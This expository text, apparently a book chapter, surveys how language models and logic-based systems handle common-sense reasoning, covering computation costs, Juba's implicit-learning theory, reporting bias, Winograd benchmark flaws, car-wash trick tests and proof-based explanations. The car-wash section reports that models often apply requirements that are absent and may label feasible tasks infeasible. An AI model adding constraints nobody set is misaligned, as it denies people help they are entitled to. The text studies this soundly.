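A transformer is fast because it uses each of its parameters about once per word piece, in one multiplication and one addition. With 175 billion parameters, each word piece takes roughly 350 billion operations. A question of 20 word pieces and an answer of 200 would take about 77 trillion.

A language model does a lot of arithmetic, but it does almost the same amount for an easy question as for an impossible one of the same length. That amount also wouldn't change if the training text had contained twice as many facts about light, whereas a prover with twice as many facts could have many times as many chains of inference to search.

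The computation per word piece isn't completely fixed. It increases in longer texts, because each piece has more earlier ones to take into account. A network of a given size can also store only a limited amount of knowledge, so developers often add parameters to increase it. But doubling the parameters only doubles the computation per word piece, and many current models use just part of the network for each piece.

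Most of the computation goes into training. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about six operations per parameter for each word piece it trains on, and two for each word piece it processes when answering. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, had 70 billion parameters and learned from about 1.4 trillion word pieces. Training it therefore took about as much computation as processing 4.2 trillion word pieces afterwards, or about 19 billion questions and answers of the length above.

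Developers can also shift the balance deliberately. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, using the same amount of training computation but four times as much data. Chinchilla also needed about a quarter as much computation to process each word piece. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites later work showing that a smaller model trained for longer can be the better choice when people will use it heavily. Cyc's builders made a similar trade when they worked out in advance which places lie inside which others, though only for that one kind of fact.

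### Answering from examples

None of this explains how a quick answer could be good. If reasoning from a knowledge base is intractable, a language model that does a fixed amount of work per word might just be guessing quickly.

Khardon and Roth (1994), in *Learning to Reason*, studied a version of this problem. The traditional plan was to learn a set of formulas and then reason from them. Khardon and Roth instead judged a program only by the answers it gave after learning, and let it store what it learned in any form. They found a class of propositional languages for which no efficient reasoning method works from formulas, but a program that learns in order to reason can be efficient. They also found a class for which such a program succeeds even though nobody knew how to learn the formulas.

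*Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) describes a way to combine learning with reasoning. Answering queries from formulas is NP-hard, and no known method could learn the formulas from random examples. A system that combines the two tasks can be efficient because it answers queries from the examples without finding the formulas.

A short calculation shows why examples are useful. Suppose each example completely describes a randomly chosen situation, and a query is a general claim, such as "if something blocks the sun, there is a shadow". The program accepts a claim if none of its examples contradicts it.

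Take a claim that fails in more than a fraction ε of all situations. The chance that one random example doesn't contradict it is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it survives m independent examples is at most

(1 − ε)^m

If there are N possible claims, the chance that any such bad claim survives is at most N times as large. Since (1 − ε)^m is no greater than e^(−εm), we can keep this chance below δ by choosing

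m ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln N + ln(1/δ) )

For a million claims, with ε and δ both 0.01, this formula gives 100 · (13.82 + 4.61), or about 1,842 examples. For a billion times as many claims, it gives only about 3,914. The program tests a claim by checking it against each example in turn, without searching for a proof.

This is a textbook argument, and Juba calls reasoning from complete examples "trivial". The argument illustrates Khardon and Roth's approach but is weaker than their theorems, which cover particular classes of formulas and queries.

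The calculation also depends on large assumptions. Each example has to show whether every relevant statement is true or false, and the examples must be drawn independently from the same range of situations as the questions. Someone has to fix the list of claims in advance, because a claim made up to fit the examples would always agree with them.

A claim that fails in only 1% of situations can still be completely wrong about something rare, which is especially awkward for common sense. Suppose one bird in 1,000 is a penguin. The claim "if it is a penguin, it flies" then fails for only those birds, and about 16% of random samples of 1,842 birds would contain no penguin to refute it. The guarantee doesn't cover exceptions like this one, which default rules were invented to handle.

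### Examples with gaps

Real descriptions leave things out. Juba gives the example of an aviary where we know that the birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time we notice that most of the birds don't eat fish, so we conclude that most of them can fly, although nobody has seen them do it.

For each bird, Juba's method adds what we have observed to the background knowledge and uses a prover to check whether "this bird flies" follows. It then counts the successes. Suppose we watch 1,000 birds and see that 900 don't eat fish. The prover can show in two steps that each of these 900 flies, because a bird that doesn't eat fish isn't a penguin, and a bird that isn't a penguin flies. It finds no proof for the other 100. With this many examples, we can be 99% confident that at least 85% of the birds fly.

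The conclusion depends on the learned knowledge that most birds in this aviary don't eat fish, but the program never writes this down. The program also has no list of learned rules to search, because inserting the observations already accounts for any such rule that holds in an example.

In *Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning*, Juba (2013) proved that the method will almost certainly accept a conclusion if that conclusion can be proved from the background knowledge together with rules that can be seen to hold in most of the examples. The running time is that of the prover on the background knowledge alone, multiplied by the number of examples. Juba proposed the method as a way to learn and use enormous amounts of common sense efficiently.

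This approach still needs a prover. The theorem applies to restricted kinds of proof that can already be searched for efficiently, such as proofs that keep only a few formulas in memory at a time. Each answer must therefore have a simple proof, even if the body of learned knowledge is huge.

The method tolerates exceptions because it follows the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in accepting rules that hold in most cases. One of Juba's examples of such a rule is the assumption that nothing changes unless an action changes it, which is very useful even though it is strictly false. A conclusion drawn from several of these rules fails no more often than the sum of their failure rates, so ten rules that each fail 1% of the time support a conclusion that fails at most 10% of the time.

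### No rules to cite

In these results, learning takes less computation because the program skips writing down what it has learned, which is often the hard step. Juba points out that an efficient way to learn even simple rules that are only mostly true would have settled what was then the central open problem in the theory of machine learning. Rader, Mocanu and colleagues, in *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic*, also describe learning explicit representations as intractable even in propositional logic.

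A user who asks for the rule behind an answer therefore gets none. The program has 900 short proofs, each about one bird, and a person could check any of them, but they may not share a single reason. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019), which extends the method to a part of first-order logic, illustrates this with characters from the X-Men comics. The knowledge base states that everyone except Logan is a mutant and that a mutant's teammates are mutants. In one example, Scott is on Logan's team, which proves that Logan is a mutant. In another, the proof uses Ororo instead. Neither proof contains the general rule that would connect these cases, which is that every other mutant is Logan's teammate.

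Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, calls this a drawback and worries that proofs about single examples may not be enough for people to oversee such a system. He also shows how to avoid it for some provers that work backwards from the question. Whenever the data support a statement needed for the proof, the program adds it to the knowledge base instead of trying to prove it, and people can read the added statements afterwards. This works only if the data reveal violations of false rules often enough. For example, if a separate coin toss decides whether each fact is hidden, a violation of a rule about three facts is fully visible only one time in eight.

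Leaving rules unwritten makes learning easier, but the theory doesn't prove that an efficient system must leave them unwritten. Juba's later method recovers the rules needed to answer one question, which is a much smaller task than writing out everything a system could learn from the data.

### Do the theorems apply to language models?

None of these theorems is about a neural network that learns to predict words. Juba's program keeps its examples and runs a prover on each of them for every question. A language model has no prover and answers from its parameters, without going back to the training text. Its training also comes with no guarantee like Juba's about how often a conclusion will be wrong.

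The theorems show that a result about reasoning from formulas needn't hold for every system that answers the same questions, but not that language models avoid those limits for the same reason. A language model can be fast simply because nobody requires it to be right every time.

The theory has also had little success on commonsense tests. Juba mentions that a system based on Valiant's approach, which writes out its learned rules, tied for first place in the 2016 Winograd competition, but no system in the original run got half the problems right.

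### What people don't bother to write

Even if the method of learning were the same, text would violate the assumption that examples are drawn at random. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme compared how often people mention things with how often those things happen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crash over 600 times as often per mile travelled.

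KNEXT extracted from text 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and 14 of the claim that a person may be on time. A program that treated these as a random sample of human behaviour would estimate that people are punctual on about one occasion in 2,200. More text of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

People try to be informative, so they mention a blue pencil but seldom a yellow one. Gordon and Van Durme call this *reporting bias*. People hardly ever state some facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, because children learn them from handling things before they can talk. Such early learning also counts against Choi's argument that people acquire their knowledge of the world through language.

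People rarely state obvious facts, but their sentences can still imply them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person normally has two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A program that counts explicit claims misses these implications. A language model has to predict the whole sentence, including the "but", and it can do so better if it has somehow learned that dropped glasses often break. It could also just have learned a common phrase, so this is only a plausible account of how models learn such facts.

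### More text or better text?

Recent work on images and captions suggests that size alone won't always fill the gaps. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined two billion captions used to train OpenCLIP, a family of models that match pictures with descriptions. People who caption a photo rarely write that the cat is left of the dog or that there are no parrots. Kamath and colleagues estimated how many captions really involved four such skills, then tested models of different sizes. Two of those models scored as follows:

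| Skill | Share of captions | Small model | Large model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (such as "left of") | 0.1% | 30.6% | 28.4% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 25% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% | 50% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43.4% | 59.0% | 11.1% |

Kamath and colleagues compared 32 models that differed in size and training data. They found that more computation did not improve reasoning about position or about before and after, and improved negation very little. Only counting, the skill with by far the most examples, improved much with size. People scored 100% on all four skills.

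Annotators supplied more of the missing information when asked for it. When Kamath and colleagues told them to mention what was absent and what came before or after, the share of captions with a negation rose from 2% to 52%, and the share that referred to time rose from 2% to 44%. In a separate experiment, they trained another model further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The amount of data was the same, so the modest extra gain came from its content.

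We can't transfer these results directly to language models, because novels and conversations contain plenty of "not" and "before", while captions are short and describe what is in view. Some models with undisclosed training data did far better in the same tests, and even those models are now old. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached 97.6% on position. Kamath and colleagues write that researchers overcame the problem in text by collecting large sets of commonsense facts for models to learn from. If so, part of the supposed advantage of learning from text came from people writing down obvious facts.

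For text, the best evidence comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which used more than 500 models to test whether choosing web documents that resemble benchmark questions makes models better at those benchmarks. The ten benchmarks included WinoGrande and PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. A program ranked the documents by their similarity to the benchmarks' training examples, and the researchers removed text that overlapped with the test questions.

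Models trained on the top-ranked documents did as well as models trained with 2.1 times the computation on text chosen by a strong existing filter, or with 4.7 times the computation on unfiltered text. They improved on nine of the ten tests. These figures are averages that include trivia and school science, so they don't measure common sense specifically. They do show that much of a model's score depends on factors other than its size and the amount of its training text.

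This was partly teaching to the test, since models aimed at the ten benchmarks lost some of their broader abilities. But when the researchers chose documents to match 39 other benchmarks, the models equalled or beat the usual methods on the original ten. Larger models also needed less filtering. The best share of documents to keep was about 3% for small training runs and a projected 30% or so for runs with a thousand times the computation. Larger models seem able to benefit from text that would not help a small one, which fits the view that broad coverage explains much of the advantage.

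Scale matters, but its effects are easier to predict for next-word prediction than for common sense. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, prediction error falls smoothly as models, data and computation grow over many orders of magnitude. But a lower error doesn't always mean a better score on a particular test, and the average error over all words can fall while the model still gets rare but important ones wrong, such as those about penguins.

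### Long chains of steps

A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers before producing each word piece (96 in GPT-3), which limits how many steps it can do when each depends on the one before. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. For example, if a ball is under one of three cups and someone swaps two cups at a time, a person would find the ball after 100 swaps by following it from one swap to the next. With enough swaps, a language model runs out of layers unless it has learned a shortcut that combines many swaps at once.

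A chain of thought eases this limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, it goes through all its layers again for every word piece and can reread the last position. The written steps give the model more computation to work with, though they may not describe how it really reached its answer. At ten word pieces per swap, 100 swaps take 1,000 passes through the network, and 200 swaps take about twice as many. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, while the computation for a blind search would grow exponentially.

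This only partly solves the problem, because the model can make a mistake at any step. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model corrects nothing, all 100 steps will be right only about 37% of the time. The cups are also an easy case because the next step is always clear. When a problem has several possible next steps, the model has to pick a promising one and, if it turns out badly, go back and try another. The model is then searching again, although it has learned from text which steps to try first.

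## How far can the language models' scores be trusted?

Language models should do well on COPA and Winograd schemas if they pick up common sense from text, but also if they have seen the questions before or if the wording gives away the answers. After models passed 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019, researchers began to check how much of that score the models would keep on stricter tests.

### Both sentences or no point

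In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suspected three problems with the scores: lax scoring, leftover cues in the sentences, and knowledge that leaked in from training data. The usual method gives one point per correct answer, so they first tightened the scoring by giving a point only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. This lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. A program that always answers "the trophy", whether the sentence contains "big" or "small", drops from 50% to zero.

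They retrained the RoBERTa model that had scored about 90% and tested it on 272 sentences, or 136 pairs. It scored 89.7% when each sentence counted separately, but 79.4% when a pair counted only if both sentences were right. It got 28 sentences wrong, each in a different pair. Because the right answer switches within a pair, the model must have chosen the same answer for both sentences in those 28 pairs, despite the changed word that should have altered its choice. The usual scoring still gave it credit for one sentence in each of these pairs.

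A score of 79.4% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so Elazar and colleagues next looked for wording that gave away the answers. They deleted the two candidates from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the model choose between the candidates, here the trophy and the suitcase. A person could only guess, but the model got both versions right in 40.4% of pairs. When given only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", it got both right in 33.9%.

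In some test sentences, an easily spotted word association points to the answer. One says that Sam broke both ankles and is walking with crutches, but that "they" should be unnecessary in a month or so. "Unnecessary" goes with crutches much better than with ankles. In earlier research, people asked to find such sentences identified 37 of the 273. Leaving these out lowered RoBERTa's strict score only from 79.4% to 79.1%. The associations that people notice therefore explain very little of the model's success, although some subtler cues remained.

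Leakage is harder to measure. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a large collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original Winograd sentences. Elazar and colleagues also worried about practice questions. A model trained on tens of thousands of pronoun problems may learn from one of them that steel is hard, then use that fact in a test question about a steel ball and a table. Its score would partly reflect what it learned from the practice questions.

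To rule this out, they tested models without any practice. They replaced the pronoun with the correct answer and hid the one word that differs between the paired sentences, as in "the trophy is too ...", so the model had to choose between "large" and "small". On the original schemas, the best model got 57.6% of pairs right and the second best got 47.8%. On WinoGrande, the larger collection by Sakaguchi and others, no model got more than 20.8%.

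Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models perform randomly, which fits their results on WinoGrande but not on the original schemas, where two models did much better than chance. They gave more weight to WinoGrande because it contains fewer cues. But it contains odd English, such as "a steel property" and "my wooden property", and they admit that this may have hurt models trained on ordinary text. The models they tested were also small by later standards. Gevers and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few solved examples, so a model can do well on it without thousands of practice questions.

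### How WinoGrande removed easy questions

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had built their collection because they doubted the high scores themselves. Paid workers wrote about 77,000 questions, and other workers checked them, keeping about 53,000. A program called AFLITE then removed questions that seemed too easy for a machine:

1. It trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and used the trained network to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
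2. It trained 64 very simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random 10,000, to predict whether the first or second option was correct.
3. It gave each question a score, the share of classifiers that answered it correctly without having trained on it.
4. It removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 75%, and started again from step 2. It stopped when fewer than 500 qualified.

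If classifiers this simple can predict an answer, the lists of numbers probably contain some pattern that reveals it. One deleted question asked what "them" refers to in a sentence about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A classifier can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey liked. AFLITE kept a question asking whether Robert, who woke at 9:00, or Samuel, who woke at 6:00, had less time to get ready for school.

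However, AFLITE can't separate cues from knowledge, because a cue can itself be common sense, such as the fact that animals like what excites them. The numbers it used also came from a trained language model, so it may have deleted some questions that RoBERTa could answer using knowledge.

AFLITE left about 12,000 questions, and scores on them were much lower. People got 94.0% of the test questions right, RoBERTa got 79.1%, and Trinh and Le's combination of language models got 50.9%, which is no better than guessing. RoBERTa needed nearly 41,000 training questions to reach its score, including the ones AFLITE had removed. When it was trained on only the 9,248 questions that passed the filter, it scored at chance, but a similar number from the unfiltered set brought it to 74.7%. It may have needed easier examples to learn the task, or it may have learned patterns that the filter had missed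 in the test questions.

Kocijan and colleagues report that a later model reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, so a filter built around one model's shortcuts evidently doesn't keep later models' scores low for long. They also found WinoGrande questions that break the rules for a proper schema. In one, Justin has bipolar disorder and Robert has anxiety, and the question is which of them "had terrible nerves recently".

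Gevers and colleagues rewrote the 1,267 WinoGrande questions that researchers usually report on, moving the blank to the end of each sentence. They dropped 82 that were ungrammatical or otherwise defective. Every model they tested did worse on the new versions. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. Gevers and colleagues found little sign that memorisation had raised the original scores.

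But they changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original sentences, they used Trinh and Le's partial score, which scores only the words after the candidate and so doesn't work when the candidate comes last. For the new versions, they used the probability of the candidate itself, which favours common words and short phrases. Some of the drop may come from the change in scoring, and we can't tell how much from this experiment.

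### The verdict of the test's authors

Kocijan and co-authors write that solving the Winograd schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". Two of the co-authors, Davis and Morgenstern, are among the three people who wrote the original Winograd paper.

Several colleagues had warned the challenge's organisers. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Davis in a letter that it would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one narrow problem without working on understanding. Others suggested making programs explain their choices, but the organisers saw no clear way to grade explanations.

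Kocijan and colleagues say the mistake arose because people seem to resolve these pronouns with knowledge about sizes, permits or gratitude, and the test's designers assumed a program would have to do the same. They also say the collection covers too little. Only one schema, for instance, involves reasoning about what someone thinks about another person's beliefs.

If a program can pass a test without common sense, a high score is weak evidence of common sense, but it isn't evidence that the program lacks it. Kocijan and colleagues themselves think it possible, and perhaps likely, that models that can solve the existing schemas would also solve schemas on other subjects. They also point out that Elazar's analysis covered models trained on labelled examples, not the newer ones that learn from plain text. Their paper dates from January 2023, so better evidence about current models has to come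 from newer tests.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. He ran the test for Opper, a company that sells access to the models. On the first try, 42 chose walking, usually because the distance was short. When he repeated the question ten times, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. One model wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the car wash, but still recommended walking.

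Opper also had a polling company ask 10,000 people the same question, and only 71.5% chose driving. Presumably, nearly all the others know that a car wash can't clean a car that is still at home, but they answered too quickly or didn't care. So we should be careful about concluding that a model lacks this knowledge because it gives the same wrong answer.

A right answer can also have more than one explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may choose driving to the car wash because it accounts for the need to bring the car, or because it is biased towards driving in general. To tell these apart, they changed the situation so that the car was no longer needed. For example, if the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the better answer.

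Their first experiment used seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They computed

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

so that a positive s favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six models favoured walking, with average scores from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1). Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car doesn't matter.

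All seven models treated the need for the car as one more reason to drive, which a short distance could outweigh, rather than as a strict requirement. A strict requirement would have made them favour driving to the car wash at every distance. For each model, the car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop scores, but from a lower starting point. The six models switched to driving only when the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

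The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, did choose driving, but partly because it only slightly favoured walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, which would bring 0.9 down to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and made models write out a reason, the same model chose driving only once in ten tries.

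For the models that companies offer only as a service, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions called CORE-100. The two versions of a pair differ by a word or so. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R how often it chooses that action when the requirement is gone. Its *selectivity* is

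S = p_A − p_R

A model that always chooses driving gets every question of the first kind right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. This follows the same principle as scoring Winograd schemas in pairs. Some of the results for ten models were:

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
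| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which their raters agreed. Even so, nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it came fourth overall because it often applied one that wasn't there. All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, and a test made up only of car-wash questions would not have revealed this mistake.

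The models still did worst on questions in which an object has to be in a particular place. When that requirement applied, they chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The models date from July 2026 or earlier.

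### Do the models know, but fail to apply it?

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems but are impossible to fulfil, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that the request was impossible and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Extra numbers in a request made failure more likely. Wu, Xue and colleagues think the models have the knowledge they need, but that prominent details, especially numbers, distract them from it.

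These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues chose their questions to find weaknesses. They had a program rewrite trick requests that a strong model had handled correctly, and kept versions that the model then got wrong.

To support their claim about knowledge, Wu and colleagues retested four models on cases in which the models had noticed the impossibility but complied anyway. When asked about the bare fact, without the planning task, the models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. But they had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so we would expect sound answers. In 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of those from the weakest models, the model carried out the whole task without objecting. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on those cases, where missing knowledge is a more serious possibility.

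Wu and colleagues also found that models did much better when told to check first whether a task is feasible. Li and colleagues caution that all of Wu's requests were impossible, so a model that called more tasks infeasible, whether or not they were, would also improve. When Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. One instruction had raised GPT-5.4's score by nine percentage points on their earlier, unpaired test, but it slightly lowered the model's selectivity on the pairs.

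*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 trick questions, measuring both how many answers were right and how many questions a model got right every time. One asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider when the internet connection is down. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, gave the right answer 80.3% of the time but got only 74.0% of the questions right every time. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the reported totals are consistent with only three, and the 74.0% would probably have been lower with more repetitions. On questions like the one about the car wash, the eight models averaged 40%. Tang says that people find all the questions trivial but did not test any people, and given the 71.5% in Opper's poll, we can't assume this is true.

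On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording, nine people averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable, from Anthropic, scored 81.9%, a difference of about four questions in 200. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model it tested, including Claude Fable, so a newer model has presumably passed the human average. A sample of nine people is too small for a slight lead on either side to matter much.

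### Reliability on easy questions

The most recent of these tests, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), comes mainly from Google DeepMind. It has 544 easy questions in families of four closely related ones. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When a model had to answer consistently across a whole family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

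Much of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right, and its errors are independent, it gets all four questions in a family right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If it instead got every question wrong in 3% of the families and every question right in the rest, it would still score 97% on whole families. The actual scores are much closer to the first pattern, and each of the top five models got at least one answer right in every family.

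The strongest models now fail mostly because they are inconsistent, and less often because they lack knowledge. A model may use a fact in one question and overlook it in the next, or when asked the same question again a minute later. The car-wash results only partly fit this description, because many of the older models overlooked the car every time.

Humanity's First Exam provides little evidence about common sense in particular. Only 16 of its 544 questions belong to the category for commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also built each family of questions around one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so scores on ordinary easy questions should be higher. Still, a 3% error rate is high for questions like these if people will rely on the answers without checking them.

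### Would a logic-based system drive?

A theorem prover would not be tempted by the short distance. It would need an axiom stating that a car can be washed at a place only if it is there:

∀c ∀p ∀t [ washedAt(c, p, t) → at(c, p, t) ]

The prover would also need axioms that driving moves both the driver and the car, that walking moves only the walker, and that nothing is in two places at once, plus a default rule that things stay where they are unless someone moves them. If the car is at home and its owner walks, the prover can derive that the car is still at home, and therefore that the car wash can't clean it. The distance doesn't appear in this derivation, so the answer would be the same at 50 metres and at 50 kilometres, ten times out of ten. Li and colleagues looked for this strict requirement in seven language models and did not find it.

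The axiom about washing would not apply to the gift card. Both plans would work, and the system could use another default rule to choose walking when the distance is short.

However, it's easy to write these axioms after reading the question. A more general axiom, that a workshop can only work on things that are there, would also cover the tyres. The couch and lamp examples require facts about how heavy things are and how much a person can carry, and the broken internet connection example requires different knowledge. The program would also have to guess what the user left out. For example, the question doesn't state that the car is at home, and if it were already at the car wash, its owner should walk.

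None of these studies included a logic-based system. Judging by CoRg's record on COPA, a logic-based system without axioms written for these questions would usually fail to derive any answer. Giving no answer is arguably better than confidently telling someone who wants to wash their car to leave it at home, but it is no more useful to them.

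## How well does a logical proof explain an answer?

A logic-based system that often fails to answer could still be worth having if its derivations explained the answers it does give. How much a derivation explains depends on its premises, its length and who is reading it.

### Why is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus give an example that shows a derivation at its best. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? In slightly simplified form, the program starts from this description:

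∃p ∃d ∃e [ person(p) ∧ daughter(p, d) ∧ sees(p, e) ∧ walking(e) ∧ performer(e, d) ∧ ¬∃f ( walking(f) ∧ performer(f, d) ∧ startsBefore(f, e) ) ]

The formula means that a person p has a daughter d and sees an event e in which d walks. The last part rules out any earlier event f in which d walked, which makes this her first step. The program also has six everyday axioms:

1. People love their children.
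2. Learning that a loved one has achieved something important makes people happy.
3. People smile when something makes them happy.
4. A person's first step is an important achievement.
5. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
6. A daughter is her parent's child.

In logic, the first of these is ∀x ∀y ( person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y) ).

Like Hyper, the program works by refutation, here starting from the negated answer that p is not smiling during e. Lenat and Marcus spell out only the beginning, but the whole derivation could go like this:

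| Step | Conclusion | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d is p's child | the situation, axiom 6 |
| 2 | p loves d | step 1, axiom 1 |
| 3 | p knows that d has walked | the situation, axiom 5 |
| 4 | d has achieved something important | the situation, axiom 4 |
| 5 | p is happy | steps 2, 3 and 4, axiom 2 |
| 6 | p is smiling | step 5, axiom 3 |
| 7 | contradiction | step 6, the negated answer |

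If the situation and the axioms are true, the negated answer must be false, so p is smiling. In English, the same chain explains why p is smiling: a daughter is a child, parents love their children, so this parent loves this daughter, and so on. Lenat and Marcus call this a strong argument rather than a proof, because the axioms are only usually true.

A reader can use the table to find a mistake and repair it. If the girl's first step took her towards a hot stove, the program would still conclude that her parent is smiling. The mistake starts at step 5, because axiom 2 has no exception for danger. Adding the exception corrects this answer and any others that were wrong for the same reason. Cyc also records the source of every fact and rule it uses, so a reader who doubts an axiom can look up where it came from.

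Going through the steps also reveals a gap. Axiom 3, as worded here, does not specify when people smile, but the question is about a smile during the event. A fully formal proof would need another rule about timing.

Cyc translates its formulas with templates and joins the results into what Lenat and Marcus call a "somewhat stilted but readable English paragraph". The argument about the smile has seven steps, but Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and few people would want to read a paragraph of that length, however well written.

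### Freezing involves cooling

The smile is easy to explain partly because Lenat and Marcus supplied exactly the axioms it needs. CoRg had to use existing knowledge bases. Its developers had not yet built a way to generate explanations, but they sketched one using a COPA question about a pond that freezes over for the winter. The more likely result is that people skated on the pond, and the alternative is that they brought boats to it.

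Hyper's model of a single sentence could run to thousands of lines. At five seconds a line, someone would need more than four hours to read 3,000 of them. CoRg's developers therefore proposed using word embeddings to pick out the words in the premise's model that were closest in meaning to the chosen answer. For "skate", these included "winter", "freezing" and "cooling". The system would then show the axioms that Hyper had used to derive the facts containing those words. One of them, simplified, is:

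∀x ( freezing(x) → ∃y ( cooling(y) ∧ subprocess(y, x) ) )

The resulting explanation is that freezing involves cooling. This is true, and Hyper did use the axiom, but it doesn't explain why people would skate. A useful explanation would mention that ice is smooth, that thick ice can hold a person's weight, and that people enjoy sliding on it. CoRg's developers acknowledged this and attributed the problem to the knowledge base, which had nothing to connect a frozen lake with winter sports.

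The sketch wouldn't faithfully explain the choice either. CoRg's neural network chose the answer, and the embeddings would select facts afterwards by similarity, whether or not those facts had influenced the network.

### The reasons MYCIN's rules left out

Better rules don't necessarily solve this problem. MYCIN, a 1970s program, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics using rules that its builders wrote with physicians. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes Clancey's attempt to teach medical students with those rules.

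When MYCIN asked a question about a patient, the user could ask why it was asking. In one of Clancey's examples, it asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weakened. If the user asks why, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. A second "why" shows that this helps determine whether the patient has taken corticosteroids, and a third shows that this helps determine which organism is causing the meningitis. The last rule in the chain treats steroids as evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.4, and for two other kinds of bacteria.

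The user now knows what MYCIN will do with the answer, but not what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. This fact was not in the rule or anywhere else in the program.

Clancey's best-known example is a rule that barred MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule contained only the age and the prohibition, not the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct.

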